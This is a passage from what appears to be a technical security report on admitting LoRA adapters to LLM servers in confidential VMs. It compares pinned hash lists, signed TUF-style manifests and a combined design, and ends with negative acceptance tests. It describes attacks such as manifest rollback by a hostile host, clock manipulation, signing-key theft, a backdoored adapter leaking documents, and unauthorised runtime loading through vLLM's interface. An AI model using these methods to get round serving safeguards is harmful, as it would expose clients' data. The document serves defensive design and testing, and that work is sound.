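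Intel's older SGX technology offered hardware counters that could only go up, but confidential VMs have no such feature. Sommer and colleagues keep the counter in a trusted outside service and release the storage keys only after checking the identity of the VM requesting them. Without this check, an attacker could attach a valid counter to a modified machine. *Rollbaccine* (2025) describes a layer beneath the filesystem that protects unmodified programs from rollback, using copies of the data on other machines.

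These systems are designed to be fast because they protect databases and logs that change constantly. Sommer and colleagues reject using SGX counters for VMs because each update takes 60 to 250 milliseconds and the counters wear out within days. Neither problem would much affect a loader that records a new manifest 14 times a week, which mainly needs a counter that the host can't reset.

A partial solution that takes less work is to write a minimum manifest version into the measured configuration and update it whenever the configuration changes for another reason. Similarly, each release of Shim contains the SBAT minimums current at the time, and Shim also applies any newer ones stored on the machine. If the operator releases new serving software every month, a newly started loader would reject any manifest more than about a month old, without any extra configuration changes.

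Trusted time can narrow this to 24 hours, but the host can also interfere with the clock. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists circumventing expiry dates among the known effects of such attacks. In SGX, the operating system or hypervisor can change the processor's time counter whenever it interrupts the protected program.

Confidential VMs are better protected. Intel's TDX detects changes that the hypervisor makes to the counter. According to Dadhania (2023), *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests*, AMD's equivalent feature prevents a malicious hypervisor from making time appear to run backwards or absurdly fast. But such a counter measures only elapsed time, so Intel recommends getting the date from an authenticated remote time server. It also advises switching off `kvmclock`, a clock that the host supplies, through an option on the measured command line.

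The loader can set its clock so that the host gains nothing by delaying the server's reply. Suppose the loader sends a nonce and its counter advances by ρ before it receives a reply with that nonce and the signed time T. The server can't have signed T before the loader sent the nonce, so the true time on arrival is between T and T + ρ. If the loader sets its clock to T + ρ, a delay can make a manifest expire early but never late. This is precise enough for a manifest that lasts 24 hours.

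Some products have taken the date from the host. Evervault's *How we built enclaves resolving clock drift in nitro enclaves* describes a platform that reset its clock from the host every five minutes, with authenticated network time planned next. This corrects accidental drift, but a hostile host could supply a false time and make the platform accept an expired manifest indefinitely.

The client has a clock that the host doesn't control. If the loader includes the manifest's version number and expiry date in its attested list of loaded adapters, the client's software can refuse a machine whose manifest has expired or is older than one that another machine has already reported. This works even if the loader has no clock and no memory of earlier manifests, as long as the measured code reports the manifest accurately.

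### Replacing a signing key

If someone steals a signing key, withdrawing the harmful files one by one doesn't help, because the thief can sign more. The operator has to make the loaders stop accepting the key.

When the key is in the measured configuration, replacing it takes 40 restarts and 50 client updates. With one key for each of 200 customers and the invented 2% annual theft rate, the operator could expect four replacements a year, or 160 restarts and 200 client updates. If the configuration contains only TUF's root file, the operator can replace a customer's key by publishing a new targets list, without restarting any machines. However, whoever controls enough root keys can then appoint new signers without changing the measurement, so the loader should report the version of the root file it uses.

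The operator should delete a stolen key from the list of approved keys rather than add it to a list of forbidden ones. ESET describes how a forbidden list can fail in shim. Organisations can add their own keys to shim's list of trusted certificates and put revoked certificates on a forbidden list that takes priority. Versions before 0.9 read only the trusted list, so an attacker who installed version 0.8 could start software signed with a revoked certificate that administrators had left on the trusted list.

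The host can also keep the loader from learning that a key has changed. A thief needs the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys to get a new file past a TUF loader. With all three and the host's help, the thief can keep getting new files accepted until the last root file the loader received expires, which is up to 90 days in the table above. The operator can shorten this period by having the root group meet more often. In an emergency, the operator can also put the new root file in the measured configuration and ask clients to reject the old measurement, which the host can't prevent.

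The operator also has to decide what to do with files it signed before the theft. It could keep accepting signatures from the old key if a log or timestamping service shows that they predate the theft. But operators seldom know exactly when a thief copied a key. If the key could have leaked at any time since March, only signatures from before March are safe to accept.

Signing everything again avoids the question. The operator compares the hashes of the 200 current adapters with the customers' own records, then signs the adapters with the new key. Without this comparison, the operator might sign the thief's adapter along with the genuine ones. For an archive of thousands of old versions, a cut-off date is more practical.

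### Adapters already in memory

Of these methods, only a restart removes an adapter that the server has already loaded. Whenever the loader receives a new manifest, it has to compare the list with the adapters in memory and unload any that are not on it. It has to do the same when a manifest expires without a replacement.

With vLLM, the loader can send a request to unload the adapter by name. The documentation doesn't specify what happens to requests that are using the adapter at that moment, so the operator has to test it. If the operator has enabled a resolver plugin, the next request for that name makes vLLM search its directory and load the files again. An attested service should leave those plugins off or have them call the loader.

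If a server has added an adapter's (α/r)BA directly to the base weights, subtracting it later may not restore them exactly, because each addition is rounded. Reloading the base model from its verified disk image is safer after a withdrawal.

Requests in progress can either finish or stop. SGLang, another open-source model server, can drain an adapter, which means finishing its current requests and starting no new ones. Its developers built this setting to keep popular adapters from crowding out the rest, and it is off by default. Draining suits an adapter that gives poor answers. If an adapter emails confidential data to strangers, the loader should cancel its requests at once and return an error. Neither choice recalls text that users have already received or emails that the model has already sent.

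An operator can also route new requests away from an adapter before the loaders remove it. Gateway API Inference Extension routes requests to model servers, and its *Adapter rollout* documentation shows a rule that sends every request for `food-review` to the adapter `food-review-v1`. Changing the rule's target would send new requests to another version. This helps with an ordinary fault, but if the gateway runs outside the TEE, a hostile host can change the rule back.

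### How long a harmful adapter stays in use

The exposure time runs from the moment the adapter starts answering users to the moment it stops. It is the sum of four parts:

E = D + P + R + U

D is the time to detect the problem and decide to act, P is the time to publish the withdrawal, R is the time until the machines or clients apply it, and U is the time to unload the adapter and end its requests.

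The calculation for the example service rests on these assumptions:

- D is 3 hours, the time customer 117 needs with hourly log checks.
- P is 30 minutes under either rule.
- With a pinned list, the operator restarts four machines at a time, and each restart takes 10 minutes. The 40 machines need 100 minutes, and the restart also clears the adapter from memory.
- With a manifest, each loader looks for a new one every 15 minutes, and current requests get up to 10 minutes to finish.
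- A hostile host keeps machines with the old list running or withholds the new manifest. The slowest of the 50 organisations takes 24 hours to delete the old measurement, and a manifest lasts 24 hours.

| | Pinned list, honest host | Pinned list, hostile host | Manifest, honest host | Manifest, hostile host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 h | 3 h | 3 h | 3 h |
| Publication | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
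| Refresh | 1 h 40 min | 24 h | 15 min | 24 h |
| Unloading | 0 | 0 | 10 min | 10 min |
| Total | 5 h 10 min | 27 h 30 min | 3 h 55 min | 27 h 40 min |

With an honest host, the manifest is an hour and a quarter faster than the pinned list because no machine restarts. The operator could cut the pinned list's total to 3 hours 40 minutes by restarting all 40 machines at once, but this would cause a 10-minute outage.

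The totals for a hostile host are almost equal, but under a pinned list a client can shorten its own exposure by acting quickly. An organisation that deletes the old measurement within an hour of the announcement is exposed for only 4 hours 30 minutes, whatever the host does. Under a manifest, acting quickly does not help unless the loader reports its manifest version and the client checks it.

The operator can also shorten the manifest's life. A one-hour life cuts the worst case from 27 hours 40 minutes to 4 hours 40 minutes, but the service then depends much more on the signer. If the automated process renews the manifest every 10 minutes and stops just before a renewal, every adapter on all 40 machines stops working 50 minutes later. A 24-hour manifest renewed every 12 hours leaves 12 hours for repairs.

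These totals also depend on quick detection. If the backdoor was already in the adapter that customer 117 submitted, nobody can detect it from the log, and the first sign may be a leaked document. If detection takes 30 days, it accounts for 720 hours of exposure, and the choice between a pinned list and a manifest changes the total by less than 4%.

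## Choosing a policy for a service and testing it

An operator can choose a rule by answering six questions in order. The operator should answer them separately for each kind of artifact, because a base model that changes twice a year and an adapter that changes every week may need different rules in the same service.

| Question | Favours pinning | Favours signatures | Favours a combination |
|---|---|---|---|
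| 1. Who are the relying parties? | Outsiders who distrust the operator | The same party that approves the files | Outsiders, only some of whom check closely |
| 2. Can they update their expected values? | Yes, at every change | No | A few times a year |
| 3. How often do artifacts change? | Monthly or less | Many times a day | Rarely for the base model, often for adapters |
| 4. Who would sign? | Only the operator | Someone the clients chose | The customer and the operator together |
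| 5. Are the weights public? | Yes | No, but the signer tests them | Public base model, private adapters |
| 6. How quickly must a bad artifact be gone? | As soon as a client decides, whatever the host does | Within days | Within hours, without restarts |

The first two answers can be enough to choose a policy. If the relying party also approves the files, as Primus does in Google's tutorial, a signature policy reduces its security only a little and saves it work. If outside clients can't update their expected values, perhaps because a phone app contains them, every change to a pinned list locks some users out, so pinning is practical only for artifacts that rarely change.

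For the third question, the operator can estimate how many changes a week the fleet and its clients can each handle. If each change restarts every machine for ten minutes, c changes a week take up 10c/10,080 of the fleet's time, so ten changes take up about 1%. Clients reach their limit much sooner. At 20 minutes per artifact, a client who spends an hour a week on review can check three. If more than three arrive each week, a pinned list protects the client little better than a signature would.

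The third and fourth answers often conflict. Frequent changes favour signatures, but if only the operator can sign, outside clients have good reason to want exact hashes. The fifth answer is rarely enough to choose a policy. Clients can recompute the hash of public weights, but for private weights they learn more from a tester's signature than from an unfamiliar hash.

The sixth answer matters most when the host may be hostile. A client that deletes an old measurement is protected at once, whereas a withdrawn manifest entry can stay in use until the manifest expires. If even one leaked document is unacceptable, neither method is quick enough, and clients need to approve each artifact before using it.

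### The combined design

In the running example, the base model changes a few times a year and the 200 adapters change every week. The operator can therefore pin the base model and the loader in the measurement and admit adapters through a signed manifest of exact hashes.

| Part | Contents | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Measured configuration | Loader and serving software, the base model's root hash, the first root file for the manifest's keys, the keys of the log and its witnesses, the witness threshold, a minimum manifest version | About once a month |
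| Signed statement for each adapter | Customer, adapter name, version, base model and file hashes, signed by the customer | With each new adapter |
| Manifest | One statement hash for each adapter name, a version number and an expiry date, signed by the operator | Daily, with a 24-hour timestamp that an automated process renews every 12 hours |
| Report to the client | Hashes of the loaded adapters, the versions of the manifest and root file, and the expiry date, all tied to the client's connection | With each new report |

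The loader checks the customer's statement and the files as under a signature policy, except that the manifest replaces the minimum version for each adapter. It also requires that:

- the manifest's signatures lead back to the root file in the measured configuration;
- the manifest and its timestamp haven't expired, and the version is neither below the measured minimum nor lower than one the loader has already seen;
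- the manifest is in the public log, under a tree head that enough witnesses have signed;
- the manifest lists the hash of the adapter's statement under the requested name.

The manifest has only one entry for each name, so the host can't choose between two current versions. The entry should also give each file's size. The specification of The Update Framework has clients stop downloading at the signed size, so a hostile server can't fill a client's memory with an endless file. The specification also forbids online keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install. The operator should therefore keep the manifest key offline between daily sessions and leave only the timestamp key online.

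Let M(v) be the set of files in manifest version v. When the loader reports version v, the client can conclude that

A(t) ⊆ M(v)

at the time of the report. Like a pinned list, M(v) is a finite list that the client can read, but the conclusion expires with the next manifest.

Tinfoil's *Simple Attestation Architecture* describes a service that already has the pinned half of this design. The operator would have to build the adapter half from parts such as a TUF client and OpenSSF signatures. This adds code to the measured program, and a long outage of the timestamp process or the witnesses would stop adapters from loading. An operator with five adapters that change once a month should pin their hashes instead.

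### The example service under three designs

The table below compares the combined design with two simpler ones. In the first, the operator pins all 200 adapters, ships changes in daily batches and logs every list. In the second, the loader accepts anything signed with one operator key, without a log or an expiry date. The table leaves out the monthly software release because it affects all three designs equally.

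For the theft, the table assumes a hostile host and the same delays as the earlier exposure estimate. It assumes that detection takes 30 days if there is no public log. A careful client is one that gets the expected hash of each adapter directly from the customer that trained it.

| | Pinned list | Signature policy | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| New measurements a week | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine restarts a week | 280 | 0 | 0 |
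| Client updates a week | 350 | 0 | 0 |
| What the thief steals | The account that publishes lists | The operator's signing key | One customer's signing key |
| Adapters at risk | All 200 | All 200 | That customer's |
| Exposure of a client that accepts routine updates | 27 h 30 min | 31 days | 27 h 40 min |
| Exposure of a careful client | None | 31 days | None |
| What clients learn | Every file that can load until the restart | Who can approve files | The exact files loaded now, and the current list of approved ones |

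In the combined design, the thief also has to get the harmful adapter through the operator's tests and into the manifest. A thief who steals the operator's manifest and timestamp keys instead can bring back old versions, but can't introduce a new file without a customer's signature. The group that holds the root keys could assign a false key to customer 117, so the operator should also log each new root file.

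The combined design suits this service best. With a pinned list, most of the 50 organisations would automate the 350 weekly updates, leaving them exposed for about as long as under the manifest. Pinning would require 280 restarts a week to protect the few that check the updates, and the combined design gives those few the same protection if they include the expected hashes in their requests. The plain signature policy takes the least work, but one stolen key exposes every client until someone notices.

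### If the clients are hospitals that audit each adapter

Suppose the 50 organisations are hospitals, and each one audits every new version of the three adapters it uses before sending patient data to that version. If an audit takes one person two days, weekly releases would take each hospital six person-days a week. The operator would have to release new versions monthly, which would reduce the work to six person-days a month.

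Pinning everything is now the best choice. A monthly batch needs one new measurement, 40 restarts and 50 client updates. After six days of auditing, a hospital takes a few minutes to record the measurement, and the decision it is recording is one it has to make anyway. If a thief adds a harmful adapter to the list, the machine's measurement will be one that no hospital has recorded, so no hospital will send it data. A log is still useful for investigators, but the hospitals no longer need it to find out about a new file.

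Each measurement covers all 200 adapters, although a hospital audits only three. The hospital checks those three entries in the list and relies on the server's code to keep the other 197 from answering its requests. The list should also keep the previous version of each adapter, so that a hospital that finds a fault can return to a version it has already audited. The hospital should name the exact hash in each request, since the host could otherwise choose which version to use.

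If the hospitals finish their audits at very different times, each can instead sign the hash of the version it tested, and the loader serves each hospital only with adapters that hospital has signed. Like Primus, the hospital is then both signer and relying party, and it gives up little compared with pinning. Its approvals still need expiry dates, because otherwise a version it has since rejected could return.

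Customers may not want to give their private adapters to 50 hospitals, and the hospitals can't share patient records for testing. Tinfoil (2026) describes a clean room for this situation that works much like Imamura's attested audits. The auditor supplies the test data and code, the model's owner supplies the weights, and the auditor receives only the results. Tinfoil developed the idea with Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, for evaluating the weights of leading AI models.

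### Tests, each with an expected refusal

An evaluator should try to bypass whichever rule the operator chooses. Reading the installed policy would not have revealed that unsigned images still ran in the case Red Hat closed without a fix.

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, part of a reference architecture for running private models on a customer's own machines, is a good starting point. It pairs each test with an expected result and the evidence to keep. For example, a machine with an altered disk image must not receive the model key, and the evaluator keeps the denial, which includes the changed measurement. The tests use a sample key that protects nothing. In the Kubernetes edition of the architecture, NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists five negative tests: a modified guest image, a graphics processor outside its confidential mode,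 expired attestation data, the wrong container runtime, and an attempt to run a command inside the container. All five "must fail closed", meaning the system refuses when a check can't succeed.

These tests cover starting a machine and releasing keys to it, but not loading an adapter into a running server, so the evaluator has to add the tests below. To keep them realistic, the operator can create two fictitious customers, A and B, and give the evaluator their signing keys. The test adapter should give a fixed, unusual answer to one question, so the evaluator can tell whether it is active even if the server's list omits it. Each test file should have only one fault, because a file with two may be refused for the wrong reason. For the second and third tests, the operator therefore has to put the faulty statement in a manifest on purpose.

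| Test | What the evaluator does | Expected refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned file | Removes the customer's signature | "Signature not found" |
| Wrong key | Signs with a newly generated key | "Invalid signature" |
| Right key, wrong customer | Signs a statement for customer B with A's key | "Key not approved for this customer" |
| Old version | Supplies last week's manifest and adapter | "Manifest older than the current one" |
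| Expired manifest | Blocks new timestamps for over 24 hours | New loads fail, and the loader removes adapters already in memory |
| File altered after checking | Uses a disk that returns genuine bytes on the first read and altered bytes on the second | For the base model, a read error. For an adapter, no second read takes place |
| Unreachable key broker | Blocks the broker and restarts the machine | An error that identifies the broker, with no default policy or old key in its place |
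| Direct call to the load interface | Sends a load request from the host and from another container in the VM | Connection refused, and the adapter never appears in the model list |

The loader should give a different reason for each refusal. Kyverno's documentation shows the first message in the table for an unsigned container image, and Kyverno returns the second for an image signed with another key. If both cases produced the same error, the evaluator couldn't tell which check had worked.

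A loader that refuses everything would pass all eight tests, so the evaluator also needs to confirm that a valid adapter loads before and after each one. The evaluator should test recovery from expiry separately. python-tuf (2022), from the developers of TUF's reference software, describes such a test for its updater. The test publishes new lists valid until day 21, moves the clock to between days 7 and 21, when the stored timestamp has expired, and checks that the updater still accepts the new lists. A loader that failed this test would stay out of service after any long interruption.

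The evaluator should run the old-version test separately for each signed file. Vulners records a serious flaw in go-tuf, a client for The Update Framework (TUF). The client checked for rollback incorrectly in every role except root, so an attacker could make it install outdated software. A test that tried only an old root file would have missed this. The evaluator should also sign a new root file three times with one key, to check that the client counts these as one signature towards the threshold, as the TUF specification requires. According to the programme of SigstoreCon (2024), the TUF and Sigstore communities maintain conformance tests for their clients, and these tests have exposed security vulnerabilities.

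Just after a restart, the loader may still accept an old manifest. If it does, the evaluator should check that the report to clients shows the old version number and that the client's software rejects the machine.

### The load interface

The direct call is the easiest attack to try. Red Hat shows that it takes three requests, to load an adapter, use it and unload it. These requests change no files and leave only an ordinary success message in the server's log. The evaluator therefore has to check the model list before the adapter is unloaded, because afterwards the list is back to normal. Requesting an adapter under an unfamiliar name is also worth testing, since a resolver plugin might fetch it.

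For production, Red Hat advises loading approved adapters when the server starts and never setting `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`, the variable that permits loading at runtime. This works with a pinned list because the machines restart for every change anyway. A service that hot-swaps adapters through vLLM's interface can't follow the advice, and AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading* lists the variable as a prerequisite for its serving platform. In the combined design, the operator has to leave the interface on and let only the loader reach it. The network rules that Red Hat recommends belong to the cluster, which a hostile host controls, so the restriction has to be part of the measured configuration.

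The loader also has to control the options in a load request. Some models divide their layers into many small networks called experts, and adapters for them come in two file layouts. If the operator has enabled mixed layouts, vLLM uses whichever layout the request declares. A wrong declaration produces garbage answers without any error, even though every hash and signature is correct. To test for this, the evaluator can request a genuine adapter with the wrong layout option. The loader should ignore the option and use the layout given in the signed files.

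### What to record

NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* lists the items a deployment should record and who is responsible for each. For model files, the items are the encrypted artifact, its storage location, its signatures, the start-up service, the measurements, the key identifiers and the policy versions. The checklist also includes the sample key and model, the positive and negative tests, and the expected errors. For the combined design, each test result should also include the manifest and root file versions, the adapter's hash and the reason for any refusal.

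A test result applies to every machine with the same measurement, so the evaluator doesn't need to repeat the eight tests on all 40. The evaluator does need to repeat them after each monthly release and whenever something outside the measurement changes. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* calls for positive and negative tests after any update to the key broker or the verifier. In the combined design, the evaluator should also repeat the tests for each new root file, because it can change who may approve adapters.

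When an operator stops releasing keys in an emergency, NVIDIA's appendix calls for a record of who stopped the release, why, what was affected and how someone approves the recovery. It also recommends keeping the old expected values after an update so that operators can roll back. After withdrawing a harmful adapter version, the operator should delete its values from those kept for rollback. Otherwise, rolling back a failed update could restore the harmful version.
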